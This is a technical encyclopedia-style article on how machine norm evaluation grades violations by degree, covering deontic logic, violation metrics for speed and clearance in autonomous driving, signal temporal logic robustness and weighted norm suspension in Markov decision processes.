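# Degrees of Compliance and Partial Violation in Machine Norm Evaluation

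## Norms, violations and what can vary by degree

Machine norm evaluation uses computer programs to judge whether an act complies with a norm, a rule that requires, forbids or permits something in a given context. Robots use these programs to choose their movements, and researchers use them to score how robots and language models behave. Many of the programs return either "complied" or "violated". Others attach a number to the violation, and what that number measures matters a good deal.

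Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least 1 metre from people. In a corridor, it passes one person at 0.9 m and then another at 0.2 m. A yes-or-no representation of the norm records the two passes identically, as one violation each, even though the first person may not have noticed anything and the second was probably startled.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. The demand separates norms such as queueing, which people insist on, from habits such as putting milk in coffee, which they don't. Engineers often use the word more loosely, for any standing rule that a designer gives a machine. For instance, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict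 Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, treat a vacuum-cleaning robot's rule against damaging itself as a norm.

### Obligation in standard deontic logic

The two-valued picture has a long history in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The benchmark system, standard deontic logic, descends from the philosopher G. H. von Wright's 1951 work. It adds one symbol, $O$, to ordinary logic. If $k$ stands for "the robot keeps at least 1 metre away", then $O(k)$ means that the robot ought to do so. The same symbol also expresses prohibition and permission, since $k$ is forbidden when $O(\neg k)$ holds, where $\neg$ means "not", and permitted when it does not hold.

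The meaning of $O$ is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out a version in which every world has at least one world that is acceptable, or ideal, relative to it, and $O(p)$ is true at a world exactly when $p$ is true in all the worlds acceptable relative to that world. So $p$ and $\neg p$ cannot both be obligatory, since both would then have to be true in some acceptable world.

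In every ideal world the robot keeps its one-metre distance. $k$ is false both in the world where it passes at 0.9 m and in the world where it passes at 0.2 m, so neither world is ideal, and the semantics has no further category for them. The two-way split is even plainer in a variant that the logicians Anderson and Kanger developed independently. Anderson's form has a single constant, $s$, which is true whenever some norm is violated. It defines $O(p)$ as $\Box(\neg p \rightarrow s)$, which means that necessarily, if $p$ fails, $s$ is true. $s$ is true after either pass, and its value does not change if the robot goes on to knock over a tray after the 0.2 m pass.

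Standard deontic logic can still distinguish the two passes. Keeping 1 metre away entails keeping half a metre away, and in this logic anything entailed by an obligation is also obligatory. So the robot also ought to keep half a metre away, and only the 0.2 m pass breaks that derived obligation. Somebody could use this to rank violations, but the ranking would be an addition to the system, because the truth conditions for $O$ don't use it.

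Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, list the ideal/non-ideal split among the system's limitations because many situations require a trade-off between violations. The system also has trouble with what an agent should do after it has broken a rule. Suppose that the robot ought to keep its distance, $O(k)$, and that it ought to stay silent if it does, $O(k \rightarrow q)$. If it comes too close, it ought to give a warning, $\neg k \rightarrow O(\neg q)$. Now suppose it comes too close, $\neg k$. From $O(k)$ and $O(k \rightarrow q)$ the logic yields $O(q)$, and from $\neg k$ and $\neg k \rightarrow O(\neg q)$ it yields $O(\neg q)$. The robot ought to be silent and ought not to be, which the system rules out, although the instructions were sensible. Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, about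 a man who ought to help his neighbours and doesn't.

Logicians responded in the 1960s by ordering worlds from better to worse. A conditional obligation $O(p \mid q)$, "given $q$, it ought to be that $p$", is then true when $p$ holds in the best of the worlds where $q$ holds. In a standard example, a holiday cottage should have no fence, but if it has one, the fence should be white, and if it isn't white, it should be black. Worlds with no fence rank highest, then those with a white fence, then those with a black one, then the rest. The same approach can rank the robot's 0.9 m pass above its 0.2 m pass, which gives "less bad" a meaning. But the ordering doesn't measure how much better one world is than another, so it puts the 0.9 m pass between full compliance and the 0.2 m pass without showing which of them it is closer to.

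### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls the 0.2 m pass "worse" could mean any of several things, and it is easy to write a program that stores one of them under the name of another.

Norm strength is how strongly a norm demands compliance, and it is set before the robot moves. A hospital might treat the 1-metre rule as a courtesy in the lobby and as nearly absolute in an isolation ward. In either place, the norm is equally strong for the 0.9 m pass and the 0.2 m pass. Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, found that people consistently order prohibitions by strength, from "frowned upon" upwards. Kasenberg and Scheutz represent a norm as a positive weight and a logical formula, which keeps its strength separate from its content. Their vacuum robot has a weight of 1 for keeping rooms clean, 5 for not talking to people who are speaking, 200 for avoiding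 damage to itself and 40,000 for not letting humans come to harm.

The degree of violation is how far the act departs from what the norm requires. Here it is a length, since the robot fell 0.1 m short with one person and 0.8 m short with the other. These figures would be the same in the lobby and in the ward.

Severity is how bad the violation is overall. It may depend on the degree, the consequences and the strength of the norm, so a smaller shortfall can be a more severe violation. If the person at 0.2 m was a technician who had stepped up to inspect the robot, and the person at 0.9 m was a frail patient who was frightened and fell, most people would call the violation at 0.9 m more severe.

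Two kinds of probability are relevant here. The first is the probability that a norm applies, which a robot may be unsure of because norms depend heavily on context. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms governed various everyday scenes, 95% of the answers were each specific to a single scene. A robot that enters a lift, where nobody can keep a metre apart, may estimate a 30% chance that its distance rule still holds. The second is the probability that a norm will be obeyed, whether by this robot on its next trip or by people in general. Malle and colleagues call the share of people who comply the norm's prevalence, and they argue that a norm's strength cannot be reduced to its prevalence, since a community may keep demanding something after compliance has begun to decline. A planner can reasonably combine probability with degree, since a 50% chance of falling 0.2 m short has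 the same expected shortfall as a certainty of falling 0.1 m short. But a record of what happened should not mix them, because by then the robot either came too close or did not.

Blame is directed at an agent and depends on the agent's intentions, reasons and control, and people can think an act wrong without blaming whoever did it. Suppose a runaway trolley pushed the robot to within 0.2 m of the second person, while the 0.9 m pass happened because the robot's operator had told it to take shortcuts. The larger violation would then deserve less blame than the smaller one, or none.

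Using the same scale for different quantities adds to the confusion. Malle and colleagues describe a proposal to give every action a deontic value from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 meaning optional. Probabilities and the truth degrees of fuzzy logic also run from 0 to 1. A stored value of 0.8 could therefore mean a fairly strong prescription, an 80% chance that the rule applies, or the degree to which it is true that the robot kept its distance.

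Some recent systems keep such quantities separate. *PAVE* (2026) describes an architecture for simulated agents that sometimes have good reason to break a rule. It uses one prompt to assess how strongly the agent believes others expect it to follow the rule. The benefit of breaking the rule and the legitimacy of doing so get separate scores, and benefit alone does not permit a violation. To be legitimate, a violation must, among other things, be the smallest that would work, and compliance must be likely to cause real harm. In one worked example, an agent under time pressure at a red light gets a legitimacy score of 12, on a scale where 30 to 75 marks partial or ambiguous cases. Being in a hurry can therefore raise the benefit of crossing while barely affecting its legitimacy.

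### Why a machine needs degrees

The most pressing reason to treat violation as a matter of degree is that full compliance is sometimes impossible. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, note that resources can run short, actions can have unexpected outcomes, and doing nothing may itself break a norm. In their main example, a drone and a helicopter guard a harbour. The drone should not reveal its location, and one of them must intercept any unauthorised boat. If the helicopter is low on fuel, only the drone can intercept, which reveals its location. Every option then violates a norm, but letting the boat through is worse than revealing the drone's location.

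Kasenberg and Scheutz show that a yes-or-no planner can fail to distinguish between policies when norms conflict. A natural design is to pick the policy (the plan that assigns an action to each situation) with the highest probability of satisfying all the norms at once. If the norms cannot all be satisfied together, that probability is zero for every policy, so the planner has no basis for preferring a careful policy to a reckless one. For example, if the delivery robot is in a corridor too narrow for a metre's clearance, and a second rule forbids it to block the way by stopping, the planner ranks passing at 0.9 m and passing at 0.2 m equally.

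Their remedy is to let the robot suspend a norm for a time step, with a penalty proportional to the norm's weight. The planner then minimises the total penalty, discounting later ones. This breaks the tie between policies, but only partly in the way the corridor example requires. At each step the robot either keeps the norm or suspends it, so the penalty grows with the norm's weight and the time spent in violation, regardless of distance. A slow pass at 0.9 m would be penalised more than a quick one at 0.2 m. Gasparini and colleagues likewise rank norms by the severity of violating them while treating compliance with each norm as all or nothing. Choosing well between different norms is therefore a separate problem from choosing well within a single norm.

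A machine also needs degrees of violation to explain its conduct. Kasenberg and Scheutz want norms in a form that a robot can put into words, because an agent that responds to blame has to refer to the norm at issue. If the delivery robot's log records two incidents only as "violation", its operator cannot tell from the log which person deserves an apology. Criminal law has faced the same problem, and Gasparini and colleagues point to its principle of fair labelling, under which the name of an offence should reflect the nature and magnitude of the wrongdoing, as the American division between misdemeanours and felonies does.

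Then there are other people's violations. A robot that works among people may have to object when one of them insults a colleague, and the objection can be too harsh or too mild. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, cite an earlier experiment in which people viewed robots less favourably when the harshness of a response did not match the severity of the violation. They sketch a model of the moral value of a rebuke:

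$$U = \sum_i \left( |S_a - S_i| - |S_a - S_c| \right)$$

Here $S_a$ is the actual severity of the violation, $S_i$ is the severity that observer $i$ perceives, and $S_c$ is the severity that the robot's words convey. The rebuke gains value by correcting observers and loses value by misdescribing the act. If an insult has a severity of 8 out of 10 and the only observer puts it at 3, a rebuke that conveys a severity of 8 scores 5 − 0 = 5. One that conveys 3 scores 5 − 5 = 0, and one that conveys 1 scores 5 − 7 = −2. A separate term subtracts the embarrassment that the rebuke causes the offender in front of the others. Wen and Williams call the model naive and do not test it experimentally. Still, any model of this kind needs a value for $S_a$, and if the only values are "violated" and "not violated", an insult and an assault call for the same rebuke.

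### The case for yes-or-no rules

A fixed threshold is still useful because it is easy to check. Anyone with a tape measure can tell whether the robot came within a metre, whereas checking a severity score means estimating fright and risk of injury and defending a formula for combining them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that clear rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. It also acknowledges that rules fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly. It generally favors judgment, and reserves rules mainly for cases where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment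 would reward manipulation.

A rule can be clear without being yes-or-no, as with a table of fines that rise with a driver's speed. The worry about manipulation still applies to graded rules, however. Once a robot treats 0.9 m as only a minor violation, a person in a hurry can persuade it to give up ten centimetres at a time, with no obvious point at which it should refuse.

Yes-or-no scoring also makes results easy to compare. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three AI planners, which turn an image and an instruction into a sequence of actions, on 550 simulated everyday scenes. In each scene the planner could reach its goal with or without breaking a norm that the instruction left out, such as using the crosswalk or waiting in a queue. Each trial was scored 0 or 1 for the goal and 0 or 1 for the norm, and any violation meant a 0 for the norm even if the planner then reached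 its goal. Without any hint about norms, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and complied with the norm in 24.7%. These figures can be compared without deciding whether jumping a queue is worse than leaving a tap running. But because all violations count the same, a planner that replaced serious violations with trivial ones would show no improvement.

A designer can measure degrees of violation and still keep a strict line between compliance and violation. A violation metric is a function that assigns zero to full compliance and larger numbers to worse violations, so any value above zero counts as a violation. A yes-or-no record holds less information, because no one can recover shortfalls of 0.1 m and 0.8 m from two entries that both read "violated". The delivery robot could therefore record every shortfall in metres and still treat the 1-metre line as non-negotiable whenever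 it is able to keep to it.

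## Measuring the size of a violation on a continuous scale

The delivery robot's shortfalls of 0.1 m and 0.8 m each describe a single moment. A trip contains thousands of moments, but a program that compares whole trips usually needs one number per norm for each trip. There are many ways to combine the measurements into that number, and the choice can change which trip is rated worse.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, set out the basic idea. They worked at nuTonomy, a company that developed self-driving cars, and wanted to specify what a car should do when it cannot obey every rule at once. They define a rule as a function

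$$r : \Xi \to \mathbb{R}_+$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of possible outcomes and $\mathbb{R}_+$ is the set of non-negative numbers. An outcome is a full history of the scene, including the movements of everyone else on the road. So a rule, for them, simply is a violation metric, with $r(x) = 0$ for full compliance. A designer can write the function from first principles or have a program learn it from data.

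Their approach has no concept of an infeasible outcome, so the metric must rank the car's options even when all of them are bad. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give an everyday example from Singapore's official driving handbooks, which suggest a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and prohibit crossing a solid double white line. In a narrow lane with a badly parked vehicle, a self-driving car may be unable to get past without breaking one of these rules.

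### One speed limit, several metrics

Censi and colleagues illustrate the choice of metric with a speed limit of 45 km/h. The naive metric is 0 if the car always stays below 45 km/h and 1 otherwise. They consider it of little practical use because a car that has reached 46 km/h can go on to 90 km/h without increasing its score. A better metric is the time the car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to speed scores better if it stops speeding sooner. They also suggest multiplying that time by the peak excess, which is the car's highest speed minus 45 km/h.

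One car breaks a 45 km/h limit by driving at 50 km/h for 60 seconds, and another by driving at 75 km/h for 10 seconds. Both stay within the limit for the rest of their trips. The yes-or-no metric gives both a 1. The first drive is six times as bad when measured by time above the limit, but the second is six times as bad when measured by peak excess, which is 30 km/h rather than 5 km/h. Multiplying time by excess gives both drives the same score, since 60 × 5 and 10 × 30 are both 300.

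That tie has a physical meaning, because speed multiplied by time is distance. Each car's 300 km/h-seconds is about 83 metres, which is how much further it travelled than it would have at exactly 45 km/h. But the product gives this extra distance only when the excess is constant. Suppose a car drives at 46 km/h for 59 seconds and then at 75 km/h for one second. It has been over the limit for 60 seconds with a peak excess of 30 km/h, so the product is 1,800. Adding up the excess second by second gives only 89. The product is too large because it applies the peak excess to the whole minute.

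Squaring the excess gives yet another answer. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) scores speeding over a trip of length $T$ as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \max\left(0, \frac{v(t) - v_{\text{limit}}}{v_{\text{max}}}\right)^2 dt}$$

where $v(t)$ is the car's speed at time $t$ and $v_{\text{max}}$ is the highest speed the car can reach. Because of the square, doubling the excess counts for as much as quadrupling the time. Leaving out the division by $v_{\text{max}}$, which only rescales the score, the five metrics compare as follows for trips that last 100 seconds in all.

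| Metric | 50 km/h for 60 s | 75 km/h for 10 s | Worse drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Time above the limit | 60 s | 10 s | 50 km/h |
| Peak excess | 5 km/h | 30 km/h | 75 km/h |
| Time × peak excess | 300 | 300 | Tie |
| Root-mean-square excess | 3.9 km/h | 9.5 km/h | 75 km/h |

All of these metrics classify the same drives as compliant, and the text of the speed limit gives no reason to prefer one of them. The choice is normative because it depends on what the limit is for. If it exists to make crashes less deadly, there is a reason to prefer a metric that penalises high speeds heavily, but if it exists to give residents a quiet street, how long the noise lasts may matter more. The choice also affects what the car does, since a planner forced to choose between these two drives would drive at 75 km/h under the duration metric and take the slower drive under the peak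 metric.

For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues propose measuring the violation by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then lowers the score even when the car cannot avoid hitting somebody. Since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, slowing from 40 to 20 km/h before the impact removes three quarters of the car's kinetic energy. This metric measures a consequence of breaking the rule, so it is closer to severity than to the degree of violation. It also scores every near miss as zero, so a designer who cares about near misses needs a separate clearance rule.

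### From single moments to a whole trip

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer account of the same driving system and calculates a score in three steps. It scores the violation at each instant, combines these scores into one for each road user that the car encounters, and combines those into a total. A designer can combine the scores by taking the maximum, adding or integrating them, or using some form of average.

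*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* scores how far a car violates a rule on clearance from pedestrians. The required clearance is a fixed distance plus an amount that grows with speed. In the paper's simulations, this is 1 metre plus 0.067 metres for every metre per second, so a car moving at 3 m/s must keep about 1.2 m away. The score at each instant is the shortfall as a fraction of the clearance required at top speed (1.67 m), squared. Each pedestrian's score is its highest score at any instant, and the total is the square root of the average over all pedestrians.

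Suppose that the car, moving at 3 m/s, passes one pedestrian at 0.9 m and another at 0.2 m. Their scores are about 0.03 and 0.36, and the combined score is 0.44. If the car also passes eight other pedestrians with plenty of room, the combined score drops to 0.20, though nothing has changed for the two people it came too close to. Using the highest individual score would prevent this dilution, but then a car that frightened ten people would score no worse than a car that frightened one.

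The same set of rules combines measurements over time differently for different norms. It scores clearance from pedestrians and parked vehicles by the worst instant, clearance from moving vehicles by a time average, and speeding and lane-keeping by the root mean square. Using the worst instant for pedestrians is plausible because even a brief, very close pass can do harm, but the same could be true of a very close pass by a moving lorry.

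Continuous scores also let an evaluator judge a violation by whether a smaller one was possible. Xiao and colleagues fail a trajectory (the path a vehicle takes, with its timing) if their software can find another that violates the rules less, given the rules' order of priority. In one simulated scene, a parked vehicle, a moving vehicle and a pedestrian made it impossible for the car to satisfy all eight rules. A hand-drawn trajectory broke only the minimum-speed rule, with a violation score of 0.682. The software found a trajectory that also broke only that rule, with a score of 0.539, so the hand-drawn one failed, whereas yes-or-no scores would have rated the two equally.

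### Robustness in signal temporal logic

Writing a metric by hand for every rule is laborious, and rules often have several parts. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. It is useful here mainly because a rule written in STL comes with a numerical score, called its robustness, as well as a yes-or-no verdict. Robustness is positive when behaviour meets the rule with room to spare and negative when it falls short.

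Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed the idea for a closely related logic. Roughly, they measured how far a behaviour lies from the boundary between compliant and non-compliant behaviours. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the measure for STL. They objected to yes-or-no answers partly because the thresholds in a rule and the parameters in a model are often estimates, so it is useful to know whether a slight adjustment would turn a violation into compliance.

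The calculation starts from predicates, which are inequalities of the form $f(x) \geq 0$. The robustness of a predicate at any moment is the value of $f(x)$. For the delivery robot, the predicate is "distance minus 1 metre is at least zero". If the nearest person is 1.5, 0.9, 1.3, 0.2 and 1.4 m away in five successive readings, the robustness values are 0.5, −0.1, 0.3, −0.8 and 0.4.

Larger rules get their scores from the scores of their parts:

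$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi)$$

$$\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2) = \min(\rho(\varphi_1), \rho(\varphi_2)) \qquad \rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2) = \max(\rho(\varphi_1), \rho(\varphi_2))$$

$$\rho(\mathbf{G}\varphi) = \min_t \rho(\varphi, t) \qquad \rho(\mathbf{F}\varphi) = \max_t \rho(\varphi, t)$$

$\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". "And" takes the minimum because a joint requirement is met only as well as its least satisfied part. "Always" applies "and" across every moment, so it takes the minimum too. "Or" needs only one part to hold and "eventually" needs only one moment, so both take the maximum.

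The robot must always keep its distance, so the rule's robustness over the five readings is the smallest of the five values, −0.8. Suppose the robot must also eventually come within 0.5 m of the nurses' desk, and its closest approach is 0.2 m. That requirement has a robustness of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives the smaller value, −0.8, while joining them with "or" gives the larger, 0.3.

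Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, turn robustness into a violation cost by keeping only its negative part:

$$c = -\min(0, \rho)$$

The robot's penalty is therefore 0.8, and any compliant trip has a penalty of 0. Discarding the positive part matters because a planner that maximised raw robustness would choose a clearance of 5 m over one of 1.5 m, even though the norm requires only 1 m.

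The positive part is still useful for spotting near misses. *FixDrive* (2025), which describes a method for repairing the behaviour of self-driving cars, uses it to find when trouble began. In its example, a car's speed rises by 1 km/h at every time step. The robustness of the speed rule falls to 5 at step 55, which counts as a near miss because the user has set the warning threshold at 5, and reaches zero at step 60, when the violation occurs. Robustness can also guide learning. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) used the robustness of traffic rules as the reward when training a network to predict violations. A motion planner then used the network's output as its cost.

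Robustness tolerates measurement error well. Donzé and Maler's guarantee means that the delivery robot's "violated" verdict can be mistaken only if at least one distance reading is wrong by 0.8 m or more. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) similarly proves that, under suitable conditions, a small change in the signal can change robustness only by a proportionally small amount. A 1 cm sensor error therefore changes the robot's score by at most 1 cm, whereas it can flip a yes-or-no verdict.

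A less obvious difficulty is that the result can depend on the choice of units. Suppose the robot is 0.8 m too close to someone and also 2 km/h over a corridor speed limit. Joining the two rules with "and" takes the lower score, −2, which comes from the speeding. If the designer had measured distance in centimetres, the closeness would score −80 and determine the result. Numbers in different units have no common scale until somebody supplies one. Xiao and colleagues do this by dividing each shortfall by a maximum value for that rule. Halder and colleagues set an upper cost for most of their rules by hand and leave automatic normalisation to future work.

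### Only the worst moment counts

The robot's score of −0.8 comes entirely from the 0.2 m reading. The 0.9 m reading was also a violation, but the score would be the same without it. The score would also be the same if the robot had followed the person at 0.2 m for a minute. For an "always" rule, standard robustness is the peak-excess metric from the speed-limit example, so it also ignores how long a violation lasts.

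Donzé and Maler noticed a version of this problem in their original paper. They drew three signals, each required to rise above zero at some point within a time window. One stays above zero for much of the window, another has a short spike, and the last rises above zero just before the window ends. All three reach the same maximum, so they get the same robustness, although a slight delay would turn the last into a violation.

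Halder and colleagues show how a robustness score that depends only on a trajectory's worst point affects a planner. In their example, a car swerves out of its lane to get around a broken-down vehicle. Two possible trajectories cross the lane boundary by the same distance, so they have the same lane-keeping robustness, even though only one returns to the lane. They then drew 21 trajectories by hand for each of two moments in the manoeuvre. At the later moment, the eleven trajectories that turned back towards the lane all had the same score. The car was already outside its lane, so its starting position was the worst point on each of these trajectories, and a planner could not improve the lane-keeping score by returning sooner.

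Donzé and Maler also define a time robustness, which measures time instead of distance. For a single predicate, it is how long the predicate keeps its current truth value, counted as negative while the predicate is false. It was meant to show whether a system could tolerate events happening a little early or late, and *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) develops it into a method for controlling systems with uncertain timing. Its drawback as a measure of how bad a violation was is that it does not account for distance, so a car 10 cm outside its lane for three seconds scores the same as a car 2 m outside it for three seconds. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) gives an example with two subtasks in which an early violation dominates the time robustness, so the score is the same whether the system completes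 the later subtask or narrowly fails it.

Donzé and Maler's own remedy was to keep both kinds of information by computing a separate margin in time for every possible margin in space. For the delivery robot, this would show how long it spent within 1 m of the person, how long within half a metre, and so on. The result is a trade-off curve, which is informative for an engineer but awkward for a planner that needs one number. Halder and colleagues know of no work that optimises such a curve.

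### Averages and shares of time

Another way to make duration count is to replace the minimum with some kind of average, as *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) did early on. Halder and colleagues compare several such measures, including two from earlier work. Duration robustness is the share of time steps in violation. On 100-second trips, ignoring the minus sign, it is 0.6 for the 50 km/h drive and 0.1 for the 75 km/h drive. Duration-severity robustness is the average shortfall over all time steps, with compliant steps counted as zero. It is 3 km/h for both drives, which tie again because this measure divides their equal totals of 300 by 100 seconds.

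Measuring a violation as a share of time requires choosing a denominator. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) compares dividing by the whole observation period with dividing only by the time in which the rule applied. Its rule for safe lane changes applies only at the instant of the change, so dividing by the whole period gives a violation share close to zero. If the delivery robot spends 10 seconds near people on a 1,000-second trip and is too close for 5 of those seconds, it was in violation for 0.5% of the trip, or 50% of the time in which the rule applied. The larger figure is more informative about how the robot behaves around people.

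Some evaluators still record only whether each rule was broken at each time step. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses one with 25 driving rules. It flags a car that is less than 15 m from a red light and moving faster than 1 m/s. Counting the flagged steps measures how long the violation lasts, but a car moving at 1.1 m/s gets the same flag as one moving at 15 m/s.

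The duration of a violation can also be graded without units of time. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) describes a logic for systems that run indefinitely, with four degrees of violating "always $p$". In the mildest, $p$ fails only finitely many times. In the second, $p$ keeps failing and recovering forever. In the third, $p$ holds only finitely many times, and in the worst, it never holds. The scale suits a server or a thermostat better than a robot's shift, since one lapse and a million lapses both belong to the mildest degree.

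Averaging causes more trouble when a rule has several parts. In STL, "and" and "always" both use the minimum, so replacing it with an average changes both. A designer may want to average over time, but usually not over separate requirements. Halder and colleagues describe two specifications joined by "and", one missed by 100 and the other met by 0.1. Power-mean robustness with an exponent of 1 counts the met specification as zero and returns −50, which halves a large violation merely because the car obeyed another rule. With nine satisfied specifications instead of one, the score would be −10, so a designer could make a car look better by adding rules that it never breaks.

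A larger exponent gives the worst part more influence. With an exponent of 2, which Halder and colleagues use in their experiments, the same pair scores about −71, and the score approaches −100 as the exponent grows. But at very large exponents, the measure is almost the same as the minimum and loses the sensitivity to duration that was the reason for averaging.

Engineers use smooth approximations of the minimum because many optimisation methods need a function with a well-defined slope everywhere, and the minimum has sharp corners. These approximations have a different defect, which is that they can fall below the true minimum. With the formula and setting that Halder and colleagues use, a car that stays 0.2 m on the safe side of a limit at all 16 time steps of a plan gets a robustness of about −0.08, so it receives a small penalty even though it never violates the limit.

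### A combined measure of space and time

Halder and colleagues propose a measure that adds size and duration within each predicate and leaves the standard minimum and maximum in place everywhere else. If $p_k$ is the predicate's value at time step $k$, its robustness there is

$$\varrho_k = \operatorname{sgn}(p_k)\,\max_{\tau}\left(w\,\frac{\tau}{K} + |p_{k+\tau}|\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of steps in the planning period and $\tau$ runs over the steps after $k$ for as long as the predicate keeps the same sign. Suppose a car has just left its lane. For each later moment before it returns, the formula adds the distance it is outside the lane to the time it has been outside, with the time multiplied by the weight $w$. The largest such sum, with a minus sign, is the score. Since "and" is still a minimum, one specification missed by 100 and another met by 0.1 would score −100 or worse,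 depending on how long the violation lasted.

The weight $w$ sets how much duration counts relative to size. Over a 100-second period, ignoring rounding to time steps, the 50 km/h drive has a violation score of $0.6w + 5$ and the 75 km/h drive has a score of $0.1w + 30$. The scores are equal when $w$ is 50. Below that the 75 km/h drive is worse, and above it the 50 km/h drive is. The speed-limit example still requires a normative choice, but the measure expresses that choice as one number that people can inspect and argue about.

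Halder and colleagues say $w$ is easy to tune because a designer need only consider the range of values the predicate can take. In their main driving experiments, they set it to 15 for every predicate, with a planning period of 15 steps of 0.2 seconds. Each additional step in violation therefore adds 1 to the time term. For a lane-keeping rule measured in metres, a fifth of a second outside the lane counts as much as another metre of deviation, which very strongly favours short violations. For a rule measured in other units, the same $w$ sets a different trade-off between duration and deviation.

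The combined measure worked as designed in tests. On the hand-drawn trajectories, it separated manoeuvres that standard space robustness and time robustness scored alike. Another test simulated a busy intersection from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios, where an ambulance approached from behind and the car had to move aside. With the combined measure, the car moved to the right within the first 10 of 70 planning cycles, and its lane-keeping score was positive again after cycle 45. With a time-only measure, the car drove off the road and did not return to its lane. With standard space robustness, the car turned back, but its lane-keeping score stayed negative.

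The extra computation is modest. Across 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios, scoring one trajectory on the lane-keeping rule took 1.64 microseconds on average, compared with 0.87 for standard space robustness. The time for a whole planning cycle rose by about 6%, from 355 to 377 milliseconds.

These 1,750 scenarios test only speed. Halder and colleagues did not use them to compare how well the car drove under each measure, arguing that the quality of a plan depends heavily on the settings and specifications. The evidence that the combined measure leads to better driving therefore comes from the single intersection and the hand-drawn trajectories, and the trajectories show only that the measure can distinguish manoeuvres. Power-mean and duration-severity robustness also distinguished them. The combined measure's clearest advantage over these two is in rules with several parts, where averaging hides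 a large violation behind a small success.

The combined measure still does not account for repetition. It scores each unbroken stretch of violation separately, and "always" then takes the worst score. If the delivery robot passes ten people at 0.2 m, for one second each, and moves clear in between, it gets the same score as if it had passed only one.

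## Counting violations of rules that have no numerical scale

Rules such as "do not interrupt" and "do not steal" have no measurable quantity like speed or clearance, so a robustness value, which measures distance from a threshold, cannot grade violations of them. Planners usually grade these violations by counting how many time steps they lasted, how many people or objects they involved, or how many parts of a task went undone. Ten close passes can count as ten violations, so counting can also capture repetition, which the combined measure of Halder and colleagues misses.

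### Linear temporal logic and Markov decision processes

Many of these planners state norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula describes a sequence of time steps. Basic statements such as "the robot is talking" are simply true or false at each step. The logic joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators for time: $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") and $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually"), as in signal temporal logic, plus $\mathbf{X}$ ("at the next step") and $\mathbf{U}$ ("until"). A rule against interrupting a particular person could be

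$$\mathbf{G}(\text{personTalking} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{robotTalking})$$

which means that at every step, if the person is talking, the robot is not. The formula is true or false of the whole sequence. A single interruption makes it false for good, so a robot that has interrupted once has nothing to lose, by this standard, if it carries on.

A Markov decision process is a model of acting under uncertainty. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning example, the human moves to the other room with probability 0.125 at each step, regardless of how long they have been in the current room.

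### The cost of suspending a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz write each of the vacuum robot's norms as an LTL formula, with the weights given earlier (1 for clean rooms, 5 for not talking over people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for keeping humans from injury). Software converts each formula into an automaton, which has a finite number of states and moves between them according to what is true at each time step. Its current state records the history relevant to the norm, such as whether the robot has already interrupted someone. At each step, the robot chooses an ordinary action, such as vacuuming or docking, and also chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton moves as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the robot receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Talking over someone therefore adds a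 penalty of 5 for every step it lasts, and the norm applies in full again afterwards.

The violation cost of a norm is the discounted sum of these charges:

$$\text{Viol} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t W_t$$

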